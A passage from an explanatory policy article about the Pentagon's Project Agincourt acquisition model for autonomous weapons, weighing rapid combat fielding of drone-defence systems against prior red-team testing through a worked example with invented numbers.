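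In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Project Agincourt's leaders wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." Only combat tests systems against a fully realistic enemy, who needs no validation and has every reason to adapt. Troops also use equipment in ways developers don't foresee. The leaders did not specify in the letter when operational testing would begin.

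The case for testing first is that combat is a poor place to discover a weakness that a red team could have found in a week. The people who lose the first fights suffer the consequences, and a destroyed drone may leave no record of why it failed. The enemy also learns from the same fight, sometimes faster, and can save an exploit for a more important one. Competitions and exercises avoid these problems, but they provide the missing evidence only if someone in them is trying to beat the system.

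An example with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. Suppose a base faces ten drone attacks a month for a year. Six get through each month without a new defence system, and four get through with it. Once the enemy finds a flaw in the system, nine get through each month until engineers fix it. Testing takes three months, during which the base does not have the system.

| Time engineers need to fix the flaw in service | Field now | Test first, and find the flaw | Test first, but miss the flaw |
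|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 53 attacks get through | 54 | 59 |
| 2 months | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| 6 months | 78 | 54 | 84 |

Fielding the system at once is slightly better than testing first if engineers can fix the flaw within a month. If they need six months, testing first prevents 24 successful attacks, provided the testers find the flaw. If they miss it, the base's three-month wait results in six more successful attacks than fielding at once.

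The worst policy in this example is therefore a slow test with a weak opponent. Supporters of speed are right to object to such tests, and a quick trial against a few capable people might be more useful than a long scripted one. But they still have to show that they can repair software within weeks once it is in service, which depends on contracts, data links and engineers who are ready to respond. This example is also based on the assumption that every flaw can be repaired. If the weakness is in the sensor or the airframe, new software may not be enough.

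Before the cuts, DOT&E wrote that the department had to test both "rapidly and rigorously". One way to do this is to release a system in small numbers for limited uses while a red team keeps attacking an identical copy at home. Commanders would get some of the benefit early, and engineers might learn of a flaw before the enemy did. This fits the guidebook's advice on red teams after acceptance and the September memo's time-limited approvals. It works only if somebody pays for the red team after delivery and has the authority to withdraw the approval when the red team wins.
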